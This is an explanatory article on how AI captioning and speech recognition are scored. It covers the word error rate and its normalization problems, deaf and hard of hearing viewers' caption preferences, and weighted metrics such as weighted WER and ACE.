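# Whose judgment defines success in AI captioning and speech recognition

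## How do captioning systems work, and how is their accuracy scored?

Captions, called subtitles in Britain, are on-screen text that represents the speech and other sounds of a video, broadcast or live event. They exist mainly for people who are deaf or hard of hearing (DHH), though many hearing viewers use them too. DHH people are a varied group that includes signers, hearing aid users and people who lost their hearing late in life. For most of the history of captioned television, trained people typed or dictated the text. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text without a human transcriber, now does a growing share of that work. ASR is also used to take dictation and handle phone calls.

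The term "affected users" covers both readers, who depend on the text to know what someone said, and speakers, whose words the system turns into text. A reader who cannot hear the soundtrack has little chance of catching a plausible mistake. *The quality of live subtitling* (2013), a consultation by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives the example of "15%" appearing in place of "50%", which misinforms viewers who believe they have understood. A speaker may never see the caption that misquotes her, or may discover an error only after a phone system has taken down her account number wrongly. Some people belong to both groups, such as a deaf employee who reads the captions in a meeting and whose own speech the software also transcribes.

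### From microphone to screen

Suppose a doctor on a live news programme says, "The tests were not positive." Her microphone feeds the studio's sound mix, and the broadcaster sends that mix to a captioner, who normally hears it a few seconds before the public.

A stenographer captions speech on a machine with fewer keys than an ordinary keyboard. The keys stand for sounds, and she presses several at once, so a single stroke can produce a whole word. Software then converts the phonetic codes into normal spelling. Skilled operators exceed 200 words a minute, according to WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation. Ofcom put the training at two to five years and found that there were too few operators for the amount of live television that needed subtitles.

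That shortage led to respeaking. A respeaker listens on headphones and repeats the doctor's sentence into speech recognition software tuned to her own voice, saying the punctuation aloud, as in "the tests were not positive full stop". According to Ofcom, she also picks a text colour to distinguish the doctor from the presenter, positions the caption clear of faces, speaks the names of sound effects, and reads, corrects and releases the draft while listening to what comes next. She spends about an hour before the programme loading likely names and phrases, and hands over to a colleague after 15 to 45 minutes of respeaking. The software still sometimes mishears her, turning "grand parade" into "grandpa raid". Each correction puts her further behind the programme, so subtitling companies generally tell staff to leave small errors that a reader can work out.

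American newsrooms have another method, which feeds the presenter's script straight into the captions. It does nothing for an unscripted answer like the doctor's.

Fully automatic captioning software works directly from the soundtrack. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, classify open systems by their two main parts, an encoder that turns the audio into a numerical representation and a decoder that produces text from it. Ofcom's 2013 judgment that software could not yet make reasonable subtitles this way, because it failed on varied and overlapping voices, is out of date. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, a study from Gallaudet University in Washington, report that ASR has increasingly displaced stenographers and respeakers on US television over the past decade, and that many viewers have complained about the result.

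In live use, the recognizer has to return text while the audio is still arriving. For *mu-bench*, Li and Ray (2026) sent the same recorded phone calls to the live and offline versions of three commercial services. The two versions returned different transcripts for 35% of utterances at Google, 47% at OpenAI and 70% at Microsoft. The live version made serious errors in more utterances than the offline version at Google (16.3% against 11.9%) and Microsoft, but in fewer at OpenAI. An offline score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the same company's live captions.

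The finished text then travels back to the station, where a device called an encoder (unrelated to the encoder inside the recognizer) embeds it in the broadcast signal. For human captioning, the trip takes about three to five seconds, according to TVNewsCheck's *AI Gains Traction In Captioning Market*. The distributor combines the caption data with picture and sound and sends them out by transmitter, satellite or cable, and the viewer's receiver displays the words on the screen. Thompson and colleagues, who recorded live broadcasts in the Washington area, give typical delays of 7 to 12 seconds, so the presenter may well have moved on from the doctor by the time the caption appears.

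### Counting word errors

To score the caption, an evaluator needs a reference transcript, the text that counts as correct. Usually a human transcriber writes it. The standard score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words (in the reference but missing from the output), I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. A lower score is better.

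The counts depend on how the two texts line up, and they often differ in length. Scoring software looks for the alignment that needs the fewest edits. It does this by filling in a grid in which d(i, j) stands for the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output. Each cell takes the smallest of three values:

- d(i − 1, j) + 1, which treats the reference word as deleted;
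- d(i, j − 1) + 1, which treats the output word as inserted;
- d(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two words differ, which pairs them as a match or a substitution.

The last cell holds S + D + I for the whole text. Researchers rarely write code for this calculation. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), for instance, uses sclite, a free tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

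Take a reference that reads "30 million views on TikTok" and a caption that reads "thirty million views on tick tock". One best alignment is:

| Reference | 30 | million | views | on | TikTok | (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | thirty | million | views | on | tick | tock |
| Edit | substitution | match | match | match | substitution | insertion |

Two substitutions and one insertion over five reference words give a word error rate of 3/5, or 60%, even though the recognizer got every sound right. It spelled out a number, which counts as one error, and split a brand name in two, which counts as two.

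Evaluators deal with part of this by normalization, rewriting both texts in a common form before scoring. Typical steps are lowercasing, removing punctuation and writing numbers the same way. Once "thirty" becomes "30", only the brand name is wrong and the score drops to 2/5, or 40%. A different normalizer might write "30 million" as the single token 30000000. The reference then has four words instead of five, and the same caption scores 2/4, or 50%. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that merging number words shrinks N, so every remaining error counts for more.

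They also collected cases in which the most widely used normalizer, the one OpenAI published with its Whisper recognizer, makes matters worse. With "It's twelve twenty-five" as the reference and "It's 12:25" as the output, the normalizer turns one into "it is 1225" and the other into "it is 12 25", for a WER of 66%. A spoken list of five numbers collapses into one token on the reference side and stays as five on the other, for a WER of 500%. (There is no ceiling at 100%. As *Too Good to Be True* (2026) explains, the rate passes that point whenever insertions outnumber correct words.)

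These are edge cases, but number formats also change results on ordinary test data. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament, with and without a prompt that induces it to spell out numbers. Against a reference with spelled-out numbers and no number normalization, the prompted version had a slightly lower error rate, 8.38% against 8.46%. When they normalized the numbers in both the transcripts and the reference, the unprompted version did better, with 7.87% against 8.36%. On Polish parliamentary speech, normalizing numbers lowered Whisper's error rate from 15.34% to 13.32%. The researchers wrote their own normalizer for Polish because Whisper's handles numbers only in English.

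Li and Ray tested how far better normalization can bring automatic scoring into line with human judgment. They used calls to an AI banking agent in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin, and one native speaker per language marked whether each transcript contained a significant error. They then compared those marks with a simple rule that counts any word difference as an error. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule scored 0.10 on raw text, 0.26 after Whisper's normalizer, and 0.53 after a large language model had rewritten each output into the reference's format. However, the language model also hid 12 of the 263 significant errors by rewriting them into correct text.

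Normalizers do not help with the doctor's sentence. If the caption drops "not" and reads "The tests were positive", the alignment shows one deletion over five words, a WER of 20%. That is half the TikTok caption's normalized WER of 40%, even though a reader can sound out "tick tock" but cannot recover the missing "not". The formula gives every word the same weight, so omitting a negation raises the WER as much as omitting "the".

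WER leaves out much of what makes captions usable. It does not measure their timing or position on screen, and it does not cover speaker labels or descriptions of sounds such as applause or a siren. Evaluators also normally strip punctuation before scoring. A caption file can therefore have a WER of zero even if the captions arrive twelve seconds late, fail to identify the speaker and cover her face. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), uses broader criteria. Its *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014) requires accurate captions to reflect dialogue, other sounds and music and to identify speakers. As far as the type of programme allows, captions must also coincide with the sound, run to the end of the programme and avoid blocking important things on screen.

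### Why the word error rate persists

Speech researchers know these objections well but mostly still use WER. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) informally surveyed 305 papers on ASR performance from the 2023 to 2025 editions of Interspeech, a major speech technology conference. WER appeared in 86.6% of them, and 180 papers reported no other measure.

WER is used partly because it takes less work to calculate. Thompson and colleagues note that it requires only a reference transcript, whereas some caption metrics need manual alignment or trained assessors. It is also repeatable, since the same two texts put through the same normalizer always give the same number. That number is easy to understand, for example as five errors per hundred words. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) accept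 that WER tracks human perception poorly, but observe that the newer scores based on numerical representations of meaning are hard to interpret.

Comparing systems also requires a shared measure. As of March 2026, the public leaderboard run by Srivastav and colleagues ranked 86 systems from 26 organisations by average WER, using the same normalization procedure for all of them. But the ranking is more precise than WER can support. The ten best English systems score between 5.42% and 6.05%, a spread of 0.63 points, and number normalization alone changed Whisper's WER by 0.59 points in the English test by Kacprzak and Fraś.

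Cost is becoming a weaker argument for using WER. Li and Ray had a language model judge whether each transcript preserved the meaning, at a list price of $1.62 per thousand transcripts, and its verdicts agreed with the human raters at a kappa of 0.78. But the result depended on the model used, and the share of human-marked errors that the judge caught fell from 76% to 58% with the smallest model they tried. Anyone who has the two texts and the normalizer can recompute a WER years later, whereas a judge's score is harder to reproduce once the model behind it changes. That difference may keep WER in use for longer than its low price does.

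### Five choices inside a score

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, argue that the designer of any recognition metric has to decide what property to measure, against what reference, on what scale and with what instrument. Beyond the metric itself, a published accuracy figure also depends on whose speech was tested and what score someone decided was good enough. For captions and transcripts, the figure therefore depends on five choices: the task, the reference transcript, the speakers tested, the weighting of errors and the pass mark.

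The task comes first because a system that does well at one task can do worse at another. Cohere's Transcribe model led the leaderboard on English clips of up to about 30 seconds, with an error rate of 5.42%. On longer recordings its error rate was 9.73%, behind at least four commercial services. One of these was ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which scored 7.32% on the longer recordings but had trailed Transcribe on the short clips. Neither table measures captions as a viewer would receive them, so a broadcaster who wants to caption a two-hour debate live would learn little from the short-clip results and only some of what it needs from the long-recording results.

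When a speaker hesitates, someone has to decide whether the reference transcript should include the hesitation. Suppose the doctor actually said, "The, um, the tests were not positive," and a respeaker tidied it into "The tests were not positive." Against a reference that keeps every word, the tidy caption has two deletions in seven words, a WER of 29%. That is worse than the 20% for losing "not" from the clean sentence. If the evaluator first removes fillers such as "um", as the leaderboard does, the caption has one deletion in six words, or 17%. Ofcom regarded some editing of live speech as necessary to limit delay and keep the text readable, so scoring against a word-for-word reference can penalise a captioner for following good practice. This choice affects people who stutter much more, because a verbatim transcript of their speech can differ greatly from a transcript of their intended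 message.

An accuracy score depends on who is speaking in the test as well as on what they say. The leaderboard's short-clip ranking averages eight English test sets. Two of them, making up a quarter of the score, are audiobook readings from a single collection. The rest come from meetings, company earnings calls, financial meetings, TED talks, the European Parliament and a mix of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. A collection of interviews with African American speakers is in the long-recording track only. An average of this kind can hide high error rates for one group of speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) found that five commercial systems had error rates nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers.

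Weighting every error equally, as WER does, is also a choice. In a reading passage that Cheng and colleagues used, changing "the store" to "this store" and changing "plastic snake" to "plastic snack" each give a WER of 1.4%. In the banking calls, WER was lower when callers were giving names, codes, dates or amounts than in the rest of the conversation (15.0% against 18.7%), but the share of utterances with a significant error was much higher (28.6% against 17.0%). Part of that gap arises because Li and Ray counted any misspelled component of a name or code as significant. That is a sensible judgment about what matters to a bank's customer, but WER doesn't account for it. Caption researchers have built metrics that weight errors by severity, which require someone to decide what counts as severe.

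The last step is to set a pass mark. The WER formula does not supply one, and a ranking shows only which system is ahead. At 180 words a minute, the fastest speed Ofcom thought useful to subtitle readers, the leaderboard's best English average would mean about ten wrong words a minute. Whether that is acceptable depends on which words are wrong and who is reading. In 2013 Ofcom declined to set any quality targets, saying that too little was known about what broadcasters could reasonably achieve. A target based on what broadcasters can achieve may or may not match what a deaf viewer needs to follow the news.

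People make all five of these choices, mostly well before any caption reaches a screen. Researchers at Hugging Face, NVIDIA and the University of Cambridge built the leaderboard, and NVIDIA and Hugging Face account for 23 of its 86 ranked systems. The scripts are public and outsiders can add models, so this overlap doesn't suggest that the ranking is rigged, but it does show who takes part in decisions such as not counting fillers. At Gallaudet, by contrast, all but one of the eight researchers who tested caption metrics against viewers' ratings identify as DHH. For both captioning and speech recognition, the question is who makes these choices and how much say the readers and speakers have in them.

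## What do deaf and hard of hearing viewers want from captions?

Deaf and hard of hearing (DHH) viewers care most about correct words in captions, but they value other qualities almost as much. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) asked 25 DHH people in Germany to rate the importance of six caption qualities from 1 (not important) to 7 (very important). Some participants relied on captions alone, while others also listened through a hearing aid or cochlear implant.

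| Quality | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.2 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Capitalisation | 5.9 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Word-for-word text | 5.6 | 7 | 2.2 |
| Punctuation | 5.5 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Delay | 5.4 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Formatting | 5.2 | 6 | 1.8 |

The average ratings are close, but their spreads differ considerably. At least half the participants gave word-for-word text the top mark, yet its average was only 5.6, so the others must have rated it about four or lower on average. Ratings for delay follow the same pattern. Nearly everyone cared about accuracy, while a minority cared much less about exact wording or timing.

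### Delay, speed and placement

Late captions are especially hard for viewers who lip-read or listen while they read, because the text no longer matches the speaker's mouth or voice. One participant in the survey by Thompson and colleagues saw people on screen cheering, could not tell why, and lost track of the rest of the conversation while trying to find out. Several participants found delay more disruptive than errors, and one would have accepted incomplete captions if they kept up with the speaker.

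Speed is a separate problem, since people often talk faster than others can read, and a caption reader has to watch the picture as well. Errors seem to make this worse. Kuhn and colleagues showed their participants a ten-minute animated science film in four parts, with word error rates of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. Participants found both of the cleaner parts significantly easier to understand than either of the others. They also complained about the talking speed in the parts with more errors, although the narrator kept much the same pace throughout. (Each error rate went with a different stretch of film, so the content may explain some of the difference.)

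Viewers also want captions that don't block the action. Thompson and colleagues gave their 216 participants a video player that let them put captions anywhere, and nearly half moved them. One participant put captions at the top for sports and stock market programmes, and at the bottom for news and interviews. Another complained that some channels fix captions where they block the graphics. Most participants also changed the text size or the number of characters per line, and many chose lines longer than the 32 characters usual on American television.

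### A 2010 ranking of caption errors

In *Caption Viewer Survey*, Apone, Brooks and O'Connell (2010) asked viewers which caption errors did the most damage. They worked at the National Center for Accessible Media, part of the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, and ran the survey before speech recognition began to displace stenographers on American television. Of the 352 people who completed it online in April 2010, 175 were deaf, 42 late-deafened, 101 hard of hearing and 34 hearing. About three quarters watched television news every day.

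The researchers took 41 captions from live national news programmes to represent 17 types of error that they and their advisers had already defined. They first tried video clips, but some testers felt the survey was examining their reading skills, and many replayed the clips before answering. The final version showed 15 captions as still frames and 26 as plain text next to the words actually spoken. For each error they noticed, respondents said whether they still understood the caption or the error would somewhat affect, greatly affect or completely destroy their understanding. The table gives the share who chose either of the last two answers.

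| Type of error | Example | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission fault | "GM sto" for "GM stock" | 84.3% |
| Wrong word boundaries | "paying backpack Stan" for "paying back Pakistan" | 65.2% |
| Garbled syllables | "igbavboa" | 65.0% |
| Similar sounds, not real words | "human milating" for "humiliating" | 59.1% |
| Three or more words dropped | "figure out what the best options are going to be" left out | 58.9% |
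| Wrong word | "blogger" for "hunger" | 55.4% |
| Pronoun or general noun for a name | "this man" for the man's name | 53.3% |
| Two words from one | "might yes" for "mighty" | 47.4% |
| Word order | "would I" for "I would" | 44.7% |
| Correction on screen | "disznlts" followed by "dissidents" | 43.7% |
| Homophone | "sale" for "sail" | 37.9% |
| Repeated word | "criticism criticism" | 24.5% |
| One or two words dropped | "you know" left out | 13.7% |
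| Split compound or contraction | "did not" for "didn't" | 7.7% |
| Wrong tense | "run" for "ran" | 5.7% |
| Punctuation | full stop for a question mark | 4.6% |

Apone and colleagues give no figure for the remaining type, a singular in place of a plural.

WER counts a wrong tense and a wrong word as one substitution each, yet about ten times as many respondents rated the wrong word severe. When captioners don't know how to spell a name, they write "this man" instead. The sentence is still readable, but more than half the respondents rated the change severe because it doesn't identify the person in the news.

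Punctuation came last among the Americans, although it received 5.5 out of 7 in Germany. The Americans were judging single wrong marks in sentences they could study at leisure, while the Germans had just read ten minutes of moving captions. It is harder to mentally correct every punctuation error at the speed of speech than to fill in one missing question mark.

The survey groups also differed in how they rated live news captions, which complicates any use of viewers' opinions. Before seeing the examples, 7% of deaf respondents said that the captions had many significant errors and often left them unable to tell what someone had said, compared with 14% of hard of hearing, 17% of late-deafened and 18% of hearing respondents. Apone and colleagues suggest that people with some hearing may notice how much the captions miss, or that deaf viewers may have become better at filling gaps. If the first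 explanation is right, the viewers who depend most on captions are the least able to report what is wrong with them, and an evaluator who relies on their ratings also needs to check the captions against the soundtrack.

### Verbatim or edited?

People who make and use captions disagree about whether the text should reproduce every word. Editing can give viewers time to read and to look at the picture. Opponents object that hearing viewers get every word, while an editor who shortens the text decides for deaf viewers what they can do without. Shortened text also doesn't match the speaker's lips, and captioners need time to compose it. WebAIM's *Captioned Doesn’t Always Mean Accessible* (2026) leaves open even the small question of how to caption a lecturer who says "slide number five" and then corrects himself to six.

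The WGBH respondents tolerated small omissions. They rated dropping "actually" from "It was actually a very smart play" as a mild error, but most objected to losing three or more words. Apone and colleagues add that viewers usually dislike extensive paraphrasing, even though a paraphrase is sometimes more readable than the original speech. Their survey had no category for paraphrase, so this claim comes from their knowledge of the field rather than from the survey results.

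Kuhn and colleagues report that their focus groups clearly preferred verbatim text and minimal delay. Thompson and colleagues cite the study as showing that viewers prefer quick verbatim captions to edited captions that arrive later. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the participants never compared the two. They rated wording and delay separately and talked about captions they had used.

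A second part of the German study is relevant to delay. Sixty hearing volunteers, in groups of three, corrected automatic captions while the film was running. In one arrangement, all three worked in step with the film. In another, two of them heard the sound 10 and 20 seconds late so that they could catch what the first had missed. The groups working in step reduced the WER from 9.3% to 6.2%, and the staggered groups reduced it to 6.5%, which was not a significant difference. Each arrangement had only five groups, but the result is no evidence that a viewer who waits longer gets more accurate text. It doesn't apply to shortened captions, because the volunteers corrected errors without condensing the text.

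The focus groups also judged mistakes partly by who made them. They called automatic captions "very irritating" but human captioners' errors "forgivable", and one participant said, "A human being should still stand between AI and us". A viewer can therefore want both verbatim text and a person to correct it.

Researchers at Gallaudet University did compare edited and verbatim captions directly, in a study they presented in 2024. They wanted to find out whether verbatim captions overwhelm some viewers. According to Gallaudet University's *Gallaudet experts weigh in on caption customization and other tech advances*, they collected ratings of four versions:

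- verbatim captions;
- verbatim captions, slowed down;
- captions that ChatGPT had edited heavily;
- captions that a language model optimised for television had edited lightly.

Thompson and colleagues, several of whom worked on that study, report that slowing the video and keeping the verbatim captions helped more than having a language model edit them. They do not say how much more. The result suggests that these viewers needed more time and did not especially want fewer words. Slowing the video only suits recordings, because at 90% of normal speed an hour-long live broadcast would end nearly seven minutes late.

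Some evidence suggests that captions don't always need to be verbatim. Thompson and colleagues cite research on sports broadcasts in which showing fewer captions helped DHH viewers understand the game, because less text covered the screen. *Caption It In An Accessible Way That Is Also Enjoyable* (McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) found that departures from the exact words often disrupted TikTok viewers very little. Skipping a sentence matters less in a short video or a football match than in a news bulletin. Verbatim captions seem the safer default for news and lectures, though the support for them comes largely from viewers' stated preferences and much less from tests of comprehension.

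### Sounds, speakers and tone of voice

Captions can transcribe every word of dialogue and still leave out much of what a hearing viewer hears. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard that WebAIM quotes, call for captions to identify who is speaking and include meaningful sound effects. Speech recognizers usually omit sounds such as a slammed door because they are built to transcribe speech, as *Beyond Subtitles* (2022) points out.

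DHH viewers tend to want more detail than captions give them. The people interviewed for *An Exploration of Captioning Practices and Challenges of Individual Content Creators* (2022), a study of YouTube, found "[Music]" too vague, and all wanted captions that identified the music, such as by genre and performer. They also wanted captions for sounds that are hard to see, such as a cough or an intake of breath. For *Enhancing Non-Speech Information Communicated in Closed Captioning Through Critical Design* (2023), May, Park and Berger worked with 20 DHH people in the United States and South Africa, first interviewing viewers about their frustrations with existing captions, then building prototypes for participants to evaluate. These participants also wanted more information about sounds than current captions provide.

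More detailed captions require more decisions about what to include. Thompson and colleagues give the example of "[rock music]" and "[We will rock you by Queen playing]", which could both correctly describe the same moment. Whether the song title matters depends on the scene, and a caption for every footstep would crowd out the dialogue. Researchers at New York University and the New Jersey Institute of Technology have nearly $800,000 in public grants to build software to automate these decisions. According to NYU Tandon's *NYU and NJIT Researchers Developing AI Audio Captioning Technology*, the software will identify sounds, select those important enough to caption and adapt the descriptions to each viewer. A model would then select the sounds instead of a captioner, and its developers would have to decide whose idea of importance to train it on.

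Speaker labels matter most when several people talk. McDonnell, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Social, Environmental, and Technical*, studied live captions in small-group conversation and found that deaf and hard of hearing participants wanted to see who was speaking, how fast and how loudly. They wanted this partly so that their hearing companions would see it too and might slow down or speak up. Thompson and colleagues cite television viewers' requests for names or a different colour for each speaker. WebAIM asks whether a caption needs a label when the viewer can already see that the speaker has changed.

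Captions can also show how someone says a sentence, for example with thicker letters for loud words, red for anger and blue for calm. *CuCap* (de Lacerda Pataca, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) compared how deaf and hard of hearing people in North America and South Korea customize such captions. Thompson and colleagues cite it for finding important cultural differences, so a style that suits one group of readers may not suit another.

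Demand for this kind of styling is narrower than demand for sounds and speaker labels. In *Towards a Rich Format for Closed Captioning*, May, Williams and colleagues (2024) conclude from earlier research that only some users want emotional or customizable captions, and only in particular contexts. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of automatic captions for small groups in which DHH participants preferred the familiar look of television captions to the alternatives. Viewers probably want different styling for a drama than for a work meeting.

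### Captions in a second language

All these preferences concern written text, and for many deaf people the written language is not their first. American Sign Language (ASL) has its own vocabulary and grammar, and captions do not translate English into it. In *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*, Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 80 deaf and hard of hearing adults in the United States, 52 of whom communicated mainly in ASL and 22 mainly in English. Among those who used AI writing tools, ASL users rated their comfort with written English without such a tool at 3.6 out of 5, while English users rated theirs at 4.6. The question was about writing, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how easily respondents read captions.

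The gap arises largely because deaf children have limited access to the speech from which hearing children learn English, and it has little to do with ability. Huffman and colleagues describe how schools that insisted on speech and discouraged signing left many deaf children without full access to any language in their early years, with lasting effects on their education. An adult with that history may not have time to work out an unfamiliar word or idiom before it scrolls away, even when the live caption is accurate.

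Captions help many deaf readers. *Effect of video tutorial delivery method on D/HH students' content comprehension* (2022) cites a review of seven studies in higher education, in which captions improved deaf students' understanding and retention of science content. Deaf university students probably read better than the average deaf person, though, and reading ability affects how much captions help. *A Comparison of Comprehension Processes in Sign Language Interpreter Videos* (2015) cites one study in which stronger readers got more out of captions, and another in which deaf students understood significantly more when they used captions and sign language video together. Providing both is therefore a better aim for deaf viewers who sign than providing captions alone, although signing doesn't help the many hard of hearing and late-deafened people who don't sign.

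The same problem affects research into what viewers want. A signer who struggles with English captions may also struggle with an English questionnaire about them. Thompson and colleagues offered every question in both ASL and written form. In December 2026, the Deaf education teacher Shannon Eagen used a similarly designed survey as the case study in *Captions Are Still English*, a PDX A11Y UX talk for web designers. But translation does not guarantee a balanced sample. In the Gallaudet survey, 72% of participants used ASL as a main means of communication, but 87% rated their own English as high, so their answers are weak evidence about signers who find English hard to read.

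Editing captions may be worth reconsidering for those signers. *Design of an Automatic Adaptive Video Caption Generation Technology for Users*, from the South Korean university KAIST, describes a system in which a language model rewrites captions for sign language users, foreigners learning Korean and people with language development disorders, with a separate vocabulary database for each group. Its developers have demonstrated it on YouTube videos. Simpler wording could help viewers who can't follow verbatim captions understand a programme, but rewriting also adds a step at which the meaning can change. Some of the proficient English users in the study by Huffman and colleagues worried that DHH people with weaker English would trust AI-written text automatically.

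## How do caption metrics weigh one error against another?

Because WER counts every error equally, researchers have built metrics that give errors unequal weights. They took the weights from a survey of viewers, a comprehension test with DHH readers, the judgment of trained assessors, or statistical models of language. The choice can change which of two captions comes out ahead. Suppose a hospital doctor tells a live news programme:

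> Well, you know, the tests were not positive. I mean, we are still looking. She has asthma, so she will stay on the ward until Friday, and then she can, um, she can go home to her family in Leeds.

Automatic captioning software produces this:

> Well, you know, the tests were positive. I mean, we are still looking. She has as Emma, so she will stay on the ward until Friday, and then she can, um, she can go home to her family in leads.

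A respeaker, who tidies as she goes, produces this:

> The tests were not positive. We are still looking. She has asthma, so she will stay on the ward until Friday, and then she can go home to her family.

The doctor spoke 40 words. The software dropped one, substituted two and inserted one, for a WER of 4/40, or 10%. The respeaker dropped ten words, for a WER of 25%. The software's caption therefore scores much better, even though it reverses the test result.

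### Weighted WER

The National Center for Accessible Media used its 2010 WGBH survey of caption errors to build a weighted WER. An evaluator sorts the errors by type, multiplies the number of each type by its severity weight, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference transcript. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can now apply the metric quite as its designers intended. A patent dispute ended the software that had partly automated the sorting, and the exact weights were lost with it. People now have to classify the errors themselves. On the Center's advice, Arroyo Chavez and colleagues replaced the lost weights with the percentage of survey respondents who rated each type of error severe.

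With those percentages, the automatic caption scores well because its missing "not" gets too little weight. That error belongs to the type "one or two words dropped", which only 13.7% of respondents rated severe, probably because the survey illustrated it with harmless omissions such as "you know". "Leads" for "Leeds" is a homophone error, a type 37.9% rated severe, so it counts nearly three times as much. The automatic caption's errors add up to 0.99 over 40 words, or 2.5%. The respoken caption scores 3.6% if each gap counts as one error, mainly because two of its gaps are three words long and the survey's weight for longer gaps is 58.9%.

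Researchers disagree about whether caption users set these weights. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues trace them to surveys of caption users, while *Using BERT Embeddings to Model Word Importance in Conversational Transcripts* (2022) says they do not reflect users' priorities. The survey supports the first account for types of error. But the researchers didn't ask viewers which words in a sentence mattered most, which an evaluator would need to know to treat "not" differently from "you know".

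### ACE: predictability and meaning

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, set out to estimate importance word by word. Their metric, Automated Caption Evaluation (ACE), draws on research into how deaf people read. In work they cite, deaf readers looked directly at only about 30% of the words in a text, and tended to skip words that were easy to predict. An error in a word that readers would have skipped should do less harm than one in a word they rely on. For each error e in place of a spoken word w, ACE computes an impact score:

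I(e) = α · E(w) + (1 − α) · D(w, e)

E(w) is higher when w is harder to guess from the words around it, and D(w, e) is higher when the error e is further from w in meaning. Both range from 0 to 1, and α sets their relative weight.

To estimate E(w), the researchers blank out the word and have a language model propose candidates for the gap. In "The ___ was barking at the mailman", "dog" takes most of the probability, whereas "The meeting is scheduled on ___" leaves every day of the week open. The model relies on counts of word sequences, up to five words long, in transcripts of conversations and TED talks. It predicts separately from the words before the gap and the words after it. If a sequence never occurs in the transcripts, the model tries a shorter one and multiplies the result by 0.4. The researchers keep the 20 best candidates, rescale their probabilities P to add up to 1, and calculate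 the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

E(w) = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over the candidates c

Entropy is close to zero when one candidate has nearly all the probability, and highest when all 20 are equally likely. A final rescaling puts it between 0 and 1.

To calculate the distance D(w, e), ACE uses word2vec, a Google tool that represents each word as a list of numbers, giving similar lists to words used in similar contexts. "Request" for "requested" gives a small distance, and "launch" for "college" a large one. Dropped and inserted words have no counterpart to compare, so ACE assigns them a distance of 0.05 per letter. Losing "not" therefore gives a distance of 0.15, the same as losing "the". ACE can rate the loss of "not" as worse only if the missing word is harder to guess from context, because nothing else in the formula accounts for the reversed meaning.

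The researchers set α with data from an earlier experiment, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2016). Thirty DHH readers aged 20 to 32 had answered comprehension questions about passages containing recognition errors, and each question depended on a single sentence. For every sentence with an error, the researchers averaged the readers' scores, then searched for the α that best predicted those averages. They arrived at 0.65, which gives:

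I(e) = 0.65 · E(w) + 0.35 · D(w, e)

This weight is therefore based on what readers understood, while weighted WER is based on how severe viewers rated each error. The evidence for the comprehension-based weight is limited. The best model in the 2016 experiment predicted the effect of errors on understanding with only 62% accuracy, and the participants were thirty young adults, who cannot represent people who lost their hearing late in life.

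A sentence of N words with n errors then receives this score, where lower is better:

ACE = max I(e) / (log N − log n)

The numerator is the impact of the worst error alone. Kafle and Huenerfauth used the maximum because, on example texts, it matched their own impression of the damage better than the mean or median did, so ACE depends on their judgment as well as on the thirty readers' answers. The denominator shrinks as the share of wrong words grows, which raises the score. When there are as many errors as words, the denominator is zero, so the score is undefined for a completely garbled sentence.

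In one of their examples, two captions of the same 20-word sentence each have five errors and a WER of 25%. The first drops short words such as "on", "to" and "of", and has an ACE score of 0.28. The second turns "lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains", and scores 0.65. Since N and n are the same for both, the scores differ only because of the worst error in each caption.

### The 2017 test with DHH readers

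To test ACE, Kafle and Huenerfauth recruited 30 DHH people in and around the Rochester Institute of Technology, with an average age of 23.5. They took a video of an actor playing one side of a business meeting and ran the audio through a recognizer they expected to make many mistakes. They used its errors to make two versions of each of 45 sentences, with the same WER, between 25% and 30%, but different ACE scores. Participants saw both versions below the correct text and rated each on a ten-point scale from "useless" to "useful".

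The version with the better ACE score received the higher ratings, by a median of 2.5 points. Over all the captions, ACE correlated with the ratings at 0.74 and WER at 0.11. (The measure is Spearman's rho, on which 0 means that two rankings are unrelated and 1 that they match perfectly.)

WER had little chance of doing better, because the researchers had deliberately held it almost constant. Their result is good evidence that ACE can separate captions with almost the same WER. It doesn't show how well WER would separate a caption with 5% of its words wrong from one with 40% wrong. The participants also saw the correct sentence, which someone relying on captions in a real meeting would not have. Seeing it makes it easier to judge the harm an error does.

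### What ACE2 changed

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2019), in *Predicting the Understandability of Imperfect English Captions*, revised both halves of the method. They replaced the counts of word sequences with a neural language model, so the estimate of a word's importance uses more of the context. They also dropped the rule that only the worst error's impact counts. ACE2 also includes an error's effect on the words around it. If "kitchen" becomes "kitten", for example, the reader has more trouble with the word "area" that follows.

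ACE2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the 2017 ratings. In a new test, 12 DHH participants rated 60 captions from three recognizers, and the correlations were 0.55 for ACE2 and 0.39 for ACE. The lower figures are probably more realistic, since the researchers had picked the 2017 captions to differ in their ACE scores, but the new test had very few participants.

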